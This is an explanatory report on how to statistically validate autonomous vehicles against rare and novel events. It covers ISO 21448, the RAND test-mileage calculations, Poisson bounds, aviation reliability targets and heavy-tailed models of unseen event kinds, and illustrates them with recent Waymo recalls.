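# Heavy-tailed novelty and the statistical validation of autonomous systems

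## What must validation show, and why is novelty a problem for it?

An autonomous system, such as a driverless taxi or a cargo drone, carries out a task in the physical world without a person directing each step. Validation means showing that such a system is fit for its intended use. For a system that can hurt people, this requires evidence that its failure rate in actual use is acceptably low. The evidence may come from test tracks, simulation, supervised trials or earlier operation, but the claim is about future operation, including on roads the system has not yet driven.

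Novelty makes that claim hard to support. A system working in the open world keeps encountering objects and events that its developers have never recorded. If only a few dozen kinds exist, a long test will reveal nearly all of them. If hundreds of thousands exist, each very rare, the same test will reveal only a small part, so the test is weaker evidence about the future than its length suggests.

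Most of the examples and figures below come from driving, because most of the operating data on autonomous systems do. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. The report also uses results from aviation and software testing where they apply.

### The parts of a safety claim

In late 2026, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into closed freeway lanes. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none with a collision or an injury. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from the state's freeways. Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide and recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. A permanent fix was still to come.

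Waymo shrank its operational design domain (ODD) by stopping those trips. The ODD is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a developer intends the system to work. Shrinking it can lower risk quickly without making the software any better at handling closed lanes. But the system must stay inside its limits, and Koopman and Widen (2024) point out in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that older safety practice left this to human judgement, such as a pilot's decision to stay out of a storm. A driverless car must itself refuse trips outside its ODD and respond safely when conditions change during a trip, so developers also need evidence that it does both.

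The operational profile is the probability distribution over situations within the ODD. Two cities may have the same types of road and the same speed limits, but one has roadworks every night and the other has flash floods. A fleet that moves from one to the other has a different failure rate, even if its software stays the same.

The failure rate is the expected number of failures of a stated type per mile, hour or demand. The type must be stated because the count depends on it. The eleven freeway incidents count as zero failures if a failure means an injury, and as eleven if it means entering a closed lane. A car that stops to avoid a collision may also block a fire engine. Koopman and Widen list at least 55 occasions when robotaxis got in the way of emergency crews in San Francisco, often without anything that looks like a crash.

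Profile and failure rate fit together in a simple sum. Suppose situations of kind k turn up r(k) times per mile, and the system fails in a fraction f(k) of them. Then

failure rate = Σ r(k) × f(k), over all kinds k.

If the car meets a closed lane once in 10,000 miles and mishandles one closure in 1,000, closed lanes contribute one failure per 10 million miles. Novelty is a problem because the car's total failure rate is the sum of the contributions from all kinds of situations, including those nobody has thought to count.

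Residual risk is the risk that remains after the developer has applied all the safety measures, where risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Even without freeway driving, Waymo's cars can still meet closed lanes on city streets, and that danger is part of the residual risk. A validation claim is about the average risk that a system brings to society, such as its rate of fatal accidents. In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) distinguish this average from the risk in a single scenario, which engineers can study by staging it.

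Betschinske and colleagues illustrate how to set an acceptable failure rate with automatic emergency braking, which sometimes brakes for no reason and may cause the car behind to run into the braking car. One benchmark is the rate at which human drivers cause rear-end collisions. If a country's drivers cover 500 billion kilometres a year and have 500,000 such collisions, the benchmark is one per million kilometres, and the system should brake wrongly no more often than that. Calculating the required test distance from this benchmark takes a further step, with its own assumptions.

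A safety case combines these pieces into a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The case for a robotaxi confined to city streets would need test results and driving records supporting each step of the argument that the car stays off freeways and copes with the closures, pedestrians and weather it will find on those streets.

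Most of the arithmetic in such an argument treats observations as independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that every mile is drawn from the same distribution and the outcome of one gives no information about the next. The freeway record gives reason to be cautious about this assumption. Eight incidents in 37 days is an average of one every four or five days. If incidents arrived independently at that constant rate, three or more would fall on the same day about once in 700 days, yet three fell on 9 November. A single day picked out afterwards is weak evidence, but a shared cause is plausible because the cars run closely related software and may meet the same roadworks.

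### Known and unknown hazards

Some hazards come from broken parts, such as a failed brake controller or a loose wire. The car industry handles these under a standard called ISO 26262. The International Organization for Standardization wrote another standard, ISO 21448, for hazards that arise while every component works as built. ISO (2022) gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a highway, because its perception was not good enough for that sign in that place. The circumstance that sets off the mistake is called a "triggering condition".

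ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether the developer knows of them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. That gives four classes:

| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The developer evaluates each scenario explicitly and reduces its risk | The developer has grounds to accept the system's behaviour |
| Unknown | The developer needs statistical evidence that the total risk is low | Harmless, though nobody has yet established this |

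Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, stress the standard's point that the size of a class is the number of scenarios in it, not the risk they pose. A thousand unknown scenarios that almost never occur may matter less than one that occurs daily.

Validation needs statistical evidence because the sum above includes unknown scenarios. Engineers can stage a known scenario on a track or in simulation, measure how often the system fails, and change the design, but they can't do this for a scenario that nobody has described. Even passing ten thousand scripted tests doesn't establish how often the car will meet something outside the script. Developers can instead let the system drive under the conditions of real use, so that unknown scenarios turn up about as often as they would in service, and count the failures.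 This can put a limit on the unknown part of the sum without identifying the scenarios in it. The method works only to the extent that the test miles resemble the miles of later use, which is why Reichenbächer and colleagues want to estimate scenario probabilities from sensors in customers' cars. They say it is still an open question how best to represent the joint distribution of all the variables.

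The standard leaves much of this work to its users. Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer (2023), in *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (SOTIF is short for "safety of the intended functionality"), note that the standard lists 16 methods for evaluating residual risk but no way to measure the number or probability of hazardous scenarios. They reviewed 159 articles on generating test scenarios and concluded that existing techniques do not meet the standard's requirements. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) describes how ambiguities in terms such as "hazardous behaviour" and "scenario" carry over into the acceptance criterion that validation has to meet.

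Koopman and Widen's deeper objection is that ISO 21448, as they read it, presumes developers can arrive at a complete enough specification before deployment, even though it allows for repeated rounds of testing and discovery. However, the 2022 edition added a clause on monitoring vehicles after release, so its drafters expected some surprises. Whether the presumption holds depends on how much is left to discover at release and how fast that remainder shrinks.

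### Novelty and edge cases

To count surprises, an analyst must decide which situations to treat as the same kind of event, and a kind can be defined widely or narrowly. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) reported that Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles in spring 2026 because their software might slow for standing water on a faster road and then drive into it. The recall followed an incident on a flooded road in San Antonio. The fleet had driven so many miles that it must have encountered "water on the road" before, though "flooded fast road" may well have been new. Both descriptions are correct but lead to different counts, so any statement about the number of unseen kinds depends on how the analyst defines them.

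Novelty, or surprise, is an encounter with a kind of event that has not yet appeared in the data or testing under discussion.

"Edge case" is a looser term, and people in the industry often use it to mean something rare. Tech Brew (2026) reports that many robotaxi mishaps do not count as edge cases because they happen in relatively common situations, such as encounters with school buses. Philip Koopman, an engineer with about 30 years in self-driving safety, rejects this usage. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he defines an edge case as anything the training data lack or under-represent, however ordinary it looks to a person. Construction workers' bright vests are an edge case for a system whose training avoided construction zones. His team once found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had included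 neither rain nor roadworks.

This seems the better definition for safety purposes, because the software's performance depends on its training data and not directly on what a bystander finds odd. The definition also covers cases in which no single object is new. Koopman gives the example of a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and then go. If the person is a road worker holding the pole, the car should stop and wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Any decent training set contains people, poles and stop signs, but the right behaviour depends on how they are combined.

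A second Waymo recall of November 2026 was similar. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, it followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions at an intersection and something then briefly hid the officer from view. Officers directing traffic and obstructed views are each familiar on their own. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) explains, in the standard's terms, that an unknown critical scenario can come from an unknown factor or from an unknown combination of known ones. There are far more combinations than factors, which is one reason to expect new kinds of scenario to keep appearing.

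Koopman goes further and holds that, equipment defects aside, any mistake by an autonomous vehicle is by definition an edge case. This definition is less helpful because it lets engineers infer poor training only from the mistake itself, whereas they can search the training data for bright vests before anyone gets hurt. It also doesn't fit the school bus case well, because most of the violations that federal investigators are examining happened after Waymo said it had deployed a remedy, The Straits Times reports. Koopman answers that objectors are really disputing whether further training works. That may be true, but a car can still fail in a situation that its developers know well and have already worked on, and validation must count those failures as well as the novel ones.

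Novelties and edge cases overlap but are not the same. If test drivers have encountered ten flooded roads but the training set contains none, a flooded road is no longer a novelty in the test record but is still an edge case for the software.

### Two heavy tails

"Heavy tail" has two meanings in discussions of rare events, and they call for different statistics.

A heavy tail of kinds means that very many individually rare kinds together hold a share of probability that shrinks slowly as data grow. Suppose a fleet logs 1,000 odd encounters. Twenty familiar kinds account for 600 of them, and each of the other 400 is the only one of its kind. The next 1,000 encounters bring about 350 new kinds. No single rare kind is worth worrying about, but together the new kinds make up more than a third of the second thousand encounters. If there had been just 50 kinds, all equally common, the second thousand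 would almost certainly have brought nothing new.

When severity is heavy-tailed, a few extreme events account for most of the total loss. Suppose 1,000 cars each run into the vehicle ahead in a traffic queue. In 999 of the crashes the damage is $2,000, but in the other the vehicle ahead is a fuel tanker and the damage is $20 million. That crash makes up 91 percent of the total, even though all 1,000 are rear-end collisions of a familiar kind.

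Severity can have a heavy tail when the kinds of event do not, and vice versa. Koopman's essay introduces rare events with the Powerball lottery, where the odds of a grand prize are 1 in 292,201,338 and a sample of a million tickets is unlikely to contain one. This example is about severity, because the list of prizes is short and public, so a buyer never meets an unknown kind of outcome. His argument about driving rests mainly on the tail of kinds, the "huge numbers of rare events" whose combined risk is too large to ignore. If severity is heavy-tailed, the average loss is hard to estimate even when every kind of crash is familiar, and extreme losses need their own methods. If the distribution of kinds is heavy-tailed, the record of familiar events is a poor guide to the next new kind, even when all crashes are equally severe.

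The idea that kinds of road situations follow a heavy-tailed distribution is a hypothesis. Koopman (2018) put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on a slide for a talk, and in a later essay he still says only that edge cases are expected to follow such a distribution.

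## What does the standard mileage calculation assume?

Claims about test mileage usually rest on one short calculation. Suppose a car fails with probability λ in each mile, whatever happened in the miles before. The chance that it drives n miles without failing is (1 − λ)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−λn) when λ is small. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a long clean record becomes. To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set this chance to 5 percent and solve for λ:

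e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/n = 2.996/n ≈ 3/n.

After a million miles without a failure, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is three per million miles. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that the 95 percent means that if the true rate were above the limit, a test of this length would produce a clean record at most 5 percent of the time. It does not mean that the rate has a 95 percent probability of being below the limit. That claim would require a prior belief about the rate, which Bayesian methods supply.

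### The RAND figures

In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) used the rule in reverse to calculate how far autonomous cars would have to drive without a death to show that they are no more deadly than human drivers. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing 2.996 by that rate gives 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

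The latest full-year death rate hardly changes the required mileage. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026), from the US road safety regulator, estimates 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles in 2025, which requires 272 million miles. For the first half of 2026, NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives a rate of 1.02, which requires 294 million miles. That rate is probably too low for a whole year, since the 2025 rate was 1.05 in the first half and 1.10 over the full year. *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026*, from the non-profit National Safety Council, reports a higher rate of 1.12 for the same six months, which requires 267 million miles.

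Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles are therefore almost exactly the required distance. But they only support the claim if no death during those miles counts as a failure and if one system drove all of them, and Waymo has changed its software repeatedly. The benchmark is also a poor match for a city taxi because it covers every road and vehicle in the country, including motorcycles, whose riders die at about 20 times the overall rate. Leaving motorcycles out would lower the human death rate and increase the required distance.

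The choice of confidence level changes the distance more than the choice of year does. At 99 percent confidence, the distance rises from 272 to 419 million miles. At 50 percent, a level that Kalra and Paddock say the car industry sometimes uses for components, it falls to 63 million.

Testing for less serious failures takes far less driving because people cause them far more often. Kalra and Paddock calculate that demonstrating the human rate would take 3.9 million miles without a reported injury, or 1.6 million without a reported crash. Tests of this length are practical, but a car is also much less likely to complete them without a failure.

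### What one failure costs

When failures do occur, the Poisson distribution takes over from the simple formula. It gives the probability of each possible number of events when events happen independently at a constant average rate. If the failure rate is λ, the chance of at most m failures in n miles is

P(at most m) = e^(−λn) × [1 + λn + (λn)²/2! + … + (λn)ᵐ/m!].

Setting this to 5 percent and solving for λ gives the upper limit after m failures. When m = 0, only the first term remains, which gives the rule of three again. The right-hand column below uses the 2025 US death rate.

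| Deaths during the test | 95% upper limit on the rate | Miles needed to show at most 1.10 deaths per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n | 272 million |
| 1 | 4.74/n | 431 million |
| 2 | 6.30/n | 572 million |
| 5 | 10.51/n | 956 million |
| 10 | 16.96/n | 1,542 million |

A single death adds 159 million miles, which is more than seven years of driving for RAND's hundred cars.

Good systems will often fail the zero-death test. A car with half the human death rate can expect 1.5 deaths in 272 million miles, so it has only a 22 percent chance of recording none. Even a car ten times as safe as a human driver would fail about one time in four. Kalra and Paddock therefore treat 275 million miles as a lower bound and turn to harder questions. To estimate a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20 percent, a fleet would have to record 96 deaths, which takes 8.8 billion miles.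 If a car's death rate is 20 percent below the human rate, a test of 5 billion miles has only a 50 percent chance of detecting the improvement. Raising that chance to 80 percent takes 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the hundred cars. For a 5 percent improvement, the distance is 215 billion miles.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises such estimates for relying on the bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few, and proposes limits for zero to ten fatal crashes instead. The criticism is fair for small counts but barely affects the RAND results. The 275 million figure comes from an exact formula for zero failures, and about 43 deaths would be expected in the 5-billion-mile test, enough for the bell curve to be a reasonable approximation.

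A more serious difficulty is that the human fatality rate changes over time. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because of better vehicle design. Kalra and Paddock point out that a proper comparison would also treat the human rate as uncertain, which would require even more miles.

All of these distances are enormous for a test fleet but small compared with what a whole country drives. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, or 275 million miles about every 48 minutes. A widely used system would soon accumulate a long driving record, but only after its developers had released it.

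### The test distance in ISO 21448

ISO 21448 includes the same calculation in its Annex C. As Betschinske and colleagues set it out, the required test distance with no failures is

distance = −ln(1 − C)/A,

where C is the confidence level and A is the highest acceptable rate. Suppose, as in the earlier emergency braking example, that human drivers have one rear-end collision per million kilometres, and that engineers take this benchmark as the highest acceptable rate of wrongful braking. At 95 percent confidence the system must therefore drive 3 million kilometres without braking wrongly. The standard also allows a safety factor that makes the acceptable rate stricter than the benchmark. A factor of two would double the distance to 6 million kilometres.

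If the system brakes wrongly after 2.9 million kilometres, it has failed the test. Depending on how serious the event was, engineers must change the system and begin a new test. They may not keep driving until the error rate looks acceptable, because that gives a bad system another chance to pass.

Suppose the team responds to one failure by extending the test to 4.74 million kilometres, the distance that the Poisson formula requires for one failure. A system exactly at the limit has a 5 percent chance of passing at the first stage, and a further 2.6 percent chance of failing once during that stage and then completing the extended test without another failure. The team believes that its risk of passing such a system is 5 percent, but the real risk is 7.6 percent. It could avoid this error by planning both stages in advance, with a stricter criterion for passing at each.

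The method is practical for emergency braking, because a manufacturer can manage a few million kilometres of testing, but it becomes impractical for cars that drive themselves. Betschinske and colleagues quote a draft of ISO/TS 5083, which suggests that cars that drive themselves in some conditions but may ask a person to take over need about as much road testing as current systems under constant human supervision. By the Annex C calculation, this would not be enough, so other evidence would have to provide the rest of the assurance.

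### Aircraft software and the billion-hour target

Engineers of aircraft software faced this problem long before the car industry did. Butler and Finelli wrote *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) at NASA, where such software typically had to have a failure probability between one in 10 million and one in a billion for a flight of one to ten hours.

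Butler and Finelli treat software failures as random because a program receives an unpredictable sequence of inputs from its environment. The program itself doesn't wear out, and it handles a given input in a given state either correctly or incorrectly. It fails when an input reaches a fault. If each input has the same small probability of reaching one, failures follow the same mathematics as in the mileage calculation.

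They then considered software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. It would fail about once every 10 billion hours on average. Testing one copy until the first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years. At ten inputs per second, the requirement allows a failure probability of 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input.

The most often quoted aviation target, one failure in a billion hours, is ten times less strict. By the rule of three, supporting it at 95 percent confidence takes 3 billion hours without a failure. That is about 342,000 years of continuous operation for one copy, or 34 years for 10,000 copies.

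Butler and Finelli identify an exception. If a system receives only one input a day in use, and testers can give it a new one every tenth of a second, it could reach their stricter target in about 1.3 years of testing. Few systems like this control a moving vehicle. Flight control software takes ten or more inputs a second, and testers can't reduce that number.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, distinguish a system's reliability from the ability to demonstrate it. They argue that the requirements for the most critical software are often at or beyond the limit of what engineers can achieve, and even more often beyond what they can validate. A program might fail less than once in a billion hours even though no feasible test could confirm it. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*,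 accepts that testing can set an upper limit on the rate of unsafe failures, but finds that limit too high for systems such as avionics.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating software at its most demanding safety level, but acknowledges that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

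Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, applied the aviation target to driving. They work at Mobileye, which makes driver assistance and self-driving technology. They take the human rate to be one death per million hours of driving and assume the public will demand a rate a thousand times lower from machines, or one per billion hours. At 30 miles per hour, a billion hours is 30 billion miles.

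Their argument includes a lemma. Suppose an accident has probability p per hour, with p below 0.1, and a tester observes 1/p independent hours. The chance of seeing no accident is (1 − p)^(1/p), which is at least e^(−2), or 13.5 percent, because 1 − p is at least e^(−2p) in this range. For very small p, the chance is close to 37 percent.

In more than a third of tests, this car has no accidents, so its record is identical to that of a car that never has accidents. Any fixed rule for judging the records must then rate both cars the same, and better analysis of the data can't tell them apart.

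The lemma also means that 30 billion miles is too few for the usual 95 percent confidence. A car exactly at the target rate would have a 37 percent chance of a clean record over that distance, and lowering that chance to 5 percent takes about 90 billion miles.

The same factor helps explain an apparent conflict with RAND. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that matching human drivers takes 30 million miles, roughly a ninth of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. The confidence requirement and the benchmark each account for a factor of three. The benchmark differs because one death per million hours at 30 miles per hour is 3.3 deaths per 100 million miles, about three times the rate RAND used.

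### The assumptions

These calculations all depend on the same five conditions:

1. What happens in one mile gives no information about what happens in another.
2. The software stays the same throughout the test and afterwards.
3. The environment stays the same.
4. The test miles contain the same mix of situations as the miles of later use.
5. The testers recognise every failure.

The RAND calculation doesn't fully meet the first condition because it counts deaths. A crash that kills three people produces three deaths in the same mile, but simultaneous events are practically impossible in the Poisson model. Counting fatal crashes instead solves this problem, but crashes can still share a cause, such as a storm that affects hundreds of cars on the same evening. Those cars provide less evidence than the same number of cars driving on unrelated days.

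Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues interpret the second condition strictly. They say testing must start again if a developer changes one line of the planning software, because nobody can know that the change has introduced no new failure. Zhao and colleagues suggest a less strict reading. Many autonomous cars have a simple safety subsystem that can, for example, stop the car when the main software errs. If that subsystem prevents most accidents, the accident rate may stay roughly constant while the main software changes. Zhao and colleagues call this a first approximation, since new software also changes the errors that the subsystem must catch. An earlier study found that accident rates looked constant over time, but they do not think this finding is enough to justify assuming a constant rate.

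The developer can keep the software fixed but can't control the environment. Cities change road layouts and other drivers change their habits, so a car with unchanged software may still have a different failure rate next year.

The fourth condition is easy to overlook when the mileage total is large. On a mailing list for safety engineers, Peter Bishop read from the RAND graph that about a million miles, which a hundred cars could drive in a year, would be enough to compare crash rates. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, added that the cars would have to drive those miles "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as the human-driven fleet.

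Suppose a car fails only at closed lanes, and the test routes have a tenth as many closures per mile as the routes it will serve. A test of 3 million miles without a failure limits the failure rate on the test routes to one per million miles, but the rate in service could be ten per million. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make the same complaint about developers who collect miles on empty roads. Testing on harder routes than the car will meet in service is conservative, but only if the routes are harder in the ways that cause failures.

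Deaths are easy to recognise as failures, but many other events are difficult to judge. Butler and Finelli note that someone has to decide whether each of a program's answers was right, which can take longer than running the program. A robotaxi that delays a fire engine may record only an uneventful stop. If testers notice each failure independently with probability q, a record with no observed failures gives a limit of 3/(qn) instead of 3/n, so missing half of the failures doubles the limit.

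### Why many rare kinds do not break the bound

None of the five conditions concerns the number of kinds of event. The bound depends only on the total failure rate, and a heavy tail of kinds does not change how that total behaves, so a fleet's past mileage can support the bound even if the fleet keeps meeting new kinds of event.

To prove this, take the failure-rate sum from the previous section, with its encounter rates r(k) and failure fractions f(k), and let each kind arrive as a Poisson stream, independent of the others. Randomly selecting events from a Poisson stream leaves another Poisson stream, so failures of kind k also form one, with rate λ(k) = r(k) × f(k). The chance of no such failure in n miles is e^(−λ(k)n). Because the streams are independent, the chance of no failure of any kind is the product:

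e^(−λ(1)n) × e^(−λ(2)n) × e^(−λ(3)n) × … = e^(−[λ(1) + λ(2) + λ(3) + …]n) = e^(−λn).

Here λ is the total failure rate, and the rule of three follows from this result. For a given λ, the result doesn't depend on how many individual rates there are or how unequal they are.

The limits for one or more failures survive as well. Take two kinds whose expected numbers of failures during the test are a and b. To get m failures in total, the first kind must supply some number j and the second the remaining m − j. Adding up the possibilities gives

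Σ [e^(−a) aʲ/j!] × [e^(−b) bᵐ⁻ʲ/(m − j)!] = e^(−(a+b)) (a + b)ᵐ/m!, with j running from 0 to m,

by the binomial theorem. The right-hand side is the Poisson probability of m failures for a single stream with expected number a + b. A third kind can be added to this combined stream in the same way, then a fourth, and so on. Even an endless list of kinds causes no trouble as long as the total rate is finite.

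Two hypothetical cars each fail once per 100 million miles on average. The first has a single fault. The second has a million faults, each of which causes a failure once in 100 trillion miles. Over 300 million miles, each car will have three failures on average and a 5 percent chance of none. The second car's engineers will have seen about three of its million faults. They will know very little about what is wrong with the car, but they will know its total failure rate as well as the first car's engineers know theirs.

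A test can put a limit on the danger from events that never happened in it, because any of the million faults could have caused a failure during the test. If their combined rate had been much higher than the limit, at least one of them probably would have. A clean record is therefore evidence about their combined rate, although it is almost no evidence about any particular fault.

The proof covers only how often failures happen, so heavy-tailed severity is a separate problem. It also applies only to kinds of events that could have occurred during the test, however rare. A new type of vehicle that reaches the roads a year later could not have appeared in the test, so a test without failures puts no limit on the failures that the new vehicle may cause.

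Finally, the bound applies to the system that engineers tested, before any repair. Fixing the first car's only fault would end its failures, but fixing three of the second car's million faults would barely change its failure rate.

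## Why do new kinds of event keep arriving?

Engineers can use a test record to put an upper bound on a car's total failure rate even when they have seen only three of its million faults. To improve the car, they also need to know how much is left to discover and how fast further driving will reveal it. Both depend on how steeply probability falls from the common kinds of event to the rare ones.

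### Counting kinds

We rank the kinds of event from most common to rarest and write p(j) for the probability that the next encounter is of kind j. An encounter is any notable situation that a fleet logs, so the model counts encounters, not miles. For now, we assume that encounters are i.i.d., so the list and its probabilities never change.

The chance that n encounters all miss kind j is (1 − p(j))ⁿ, so the fleet has met that kind at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p(j))ⁿ. Adding this up over all kinds gives the expected number of kinds seen:

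K(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − p(j))ⁿ].

A kind of event that makes up one encounter in 1,000 has a 63 percent chance of appearing in the first 1,000 encounters, while a kind that makes up one in a million has a 0.1 percent chance.

The missing mass is the total probability of all kinds that have not yet appeared. Ayed, Battiston and colleagues (2018), in *On consistent estimation of the missing mass*, describe it as the probability of discovering a new type at the next draw. Kind j adds p(j) to the missing mass if all n encounters have missed it, so the expected missing mass is

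M(n) = Σ p(j) × (1 − p(j))ⁿ.

The missing mass equals K(n + 1) − K(n), the expected number of new kinds from one more encounter. It is the slope of the graph of kinds seen against encounters.

*Notes on the occupancy problem with infinitely many boxes* (Gnedin, Hansen and Pitman, 2007) studies this model with infinitely many kinds. The number of kinds seen, K(n), never stops growing, because every kind turns up eventually, but it grows more slowly than the number of encounters, n. The first J kinds on the list add at most J to the count, and the rest add, on average, at most n times their combined probability. That probability can be made as small as we like by choosing a larger J, so K(n)/n shrinks towards zero, and so does the missing mass. If the distribution is fixed, new kinds therefore always become rare eventually, and the remaining question is how quickly.

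### Power laws and geometric distributions

Suppose p(j) = c × j^(−1/α), where the constant c makes the probabilities add up to 1. The tail index α must lie between 0 and 1, because the probabilities of an endless list would add up to infinity if α were 1 or more.

After n encounters, the fleet has probably met the kinds with probabilities well above 1/n and missed those with probabilities well below it. The probability p(j) is above 1/n for about the first (cn)^α kinds, so the number of kinds seen grows as n^α. The slope of n^α is α × n^(α−1), so the missing mass falls as n^(α−1). The full results for large n are

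K(n) ≈ Γ(1 − α) × (cn)^α and M(n) ≈ α × K(n)/n.

The constant given by the gamma function Γ accounts for the rare kinds that appear by luck and the more common ones that have not appeared yet. Gnedin and colleagues prove a more general version, in which the power law may be multiplied by a slowly changing factor such as a logarithm.

Take α = 0.5, so that p(j) is proportional to 1/j². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is π²/6, which makes c about 0.61. The most common kind then accounts for 61 percent of encounters, the tenth for 0.6 percent and the hundredth for 0.006 percent. Since Γ(0.5) is √π, the formulas become

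K(n) ≈ 1.38 × √n and M(n) ≈ 0.69/√n.

After 10,000 encounters, the fleet has seen about 138 kinds and the missing mass is 0.69 percent, so about one encounter in 145 is of a new kind. After a million encounters, it has seen about 1,380 kinds and the missing mass is 0.069 percent. With a hundred times as much data, the rate of new kinds has fallen only tenfold. The second million encounters will bring about 570 more kinds. At any stage, about half of the kinds in the log have appeared just once.

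The example also works with a finite list. If the list stopped at the millionth kind, that kind would have a probability of about 6 × 10⁻¹³, and the fleet would have to log more than a trillion encounters before the end of the list made much difference.

Higher values of α make novelty far more persistent:

| Tail index α | Fall in missing mass from 100 times as much data | Increase in data needed to cut missing mass tenfold |
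|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 40-fold | 18-fold |
| 0.5 | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| 0.8 | 2.5-fold | 100,000-fold |
| 0.9 | 1.6-fold | 10 billion-fold |

In a geometric distribution, by contrast, each kind is rarer than the one before by a constant factor. If each is half as common as the last, doubling the number of encounters adds only about one new kind. The missing mass after n encounters is about 1.44/n, so a hundred times as much data cuts it about a hundredfold. Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian (2017), in *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts*, treat the geometric distribution as a borderline case among light tails and warn that its missing mass can fluctuate widely around the average.

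A geometric distribution can still contain many kinds of event. The last row of this table shows one in which each kind is only 1 percent rarer than the one before.

| Distribution | After 10,000 encounters | After a million encounters |
|---|---|---|
| p(j) proportional to 1/j² | 138 kinds seen, 0.69% missing | 1,380 kinds seen, 0.069% missing |
| Each kind half as common as the last | 14 kinds seen, 0.014% missing | 20 kinds seen, 0.00014% missing |
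| Each kind 1% rarer than the last | 516 kinds seen, 1.0% missing | 974 kinds seen, 0.010% missing |

After 10,000 encounters, the slowly falling geometric distribution has produced more kinds of event than the power law, and the kinds not yet seen have a higher total probability. After a million, that probability is about a seventh of the power law's. A long list of surprises is therefore not enough to establish a heavy tail, and an analyst has to measure how the rate of surprises falls as data accumulate.

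### Combinations of ordinary things

The formulas describe the effects of a heavy tail but don't explain why driving would have one. The most common explanation is that ordinary features combine in a huge number of ways, as Koopman's stop-sign example illustrates.

The number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of features. Suppose 20 features, such as rain, a cyclist or a parked van, each appear independently in one encounter in ten. They can form 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations. After 10,000 encounters, each feature has appeared about 1,000 times and each pair has appeared together about 100 times, yet the missing mass for full combinations is still 15 percent. After a million encounters it is 1.3 percent. A hundredfold increase in data has therefore reduced the missing mass by a factor of about 11, almost the same as in the 1/j² example.

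The resemblance to a power law can't last forever, because the list of combinations is finite. But it may last longer than any test, since the rarest combination, with all 20 features at once, has a probability of 10⁻²⁰. New combinations keep appearing even though no feature in this example is rare and the distribution never changes.

Real features are not independent. Rain brings umbrellas, glare and slower traffic together, so some combinations are much more common than they would be if features were independent. Shared causes like this can produce a heavy tail. *Zipf's law arises naturally in structured, high-dimensional data* (Aitchison, Corradi and Latham, 2014) studies data with many variables that depend on a few hidden causes. Under mild conditions, mixing data from different states of these causes gives Zipf's law, in which the probability of an observation is inversely proportional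 to its rank. This corresponds to α = 1, so it can hold only over part of an infinite list. *Zipf's law and criticality in multivariate data without fine-tuning* (Schwab, 2013) reaches a similar result for unobserved variables, without requiring special parameter values.

In driving, the hidden variable might be how busy a street is. A quiet morning has few features and the same combinations recur, whereas the end of a football match brings so many features that nearly every combination is rare. A log that combines both periods covers a much wider range of probabilities than a log of either alone. This mechanism is plausible, but Aitchison and colleagues identified hidden variables in language, neural recordings and protein sequences, not in traffic.

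### Places, inventions and reactions

Local customs also create new kinds of event. Koopman lists several from his own city, including the Pittsburgh Left, in which a driver turns left ahead of oncoming traffic just as the light turns green. Residents also use chairs to reserve parking spaces, and students run from their buses across a busy road when a class is about to start.

Whether such customs fit a fixed distribution depends on where the fleet drives. If it already serves 100 cities and keeps serving them in the same proportions, Pittsburgh's customs are among the many rare kinds of event in a fixed distribution. If it has only ever driven in Phoenix, moving to Pittsburgh changes the distribution, and the missing mass estimated from the Phoenix log no longer applies.

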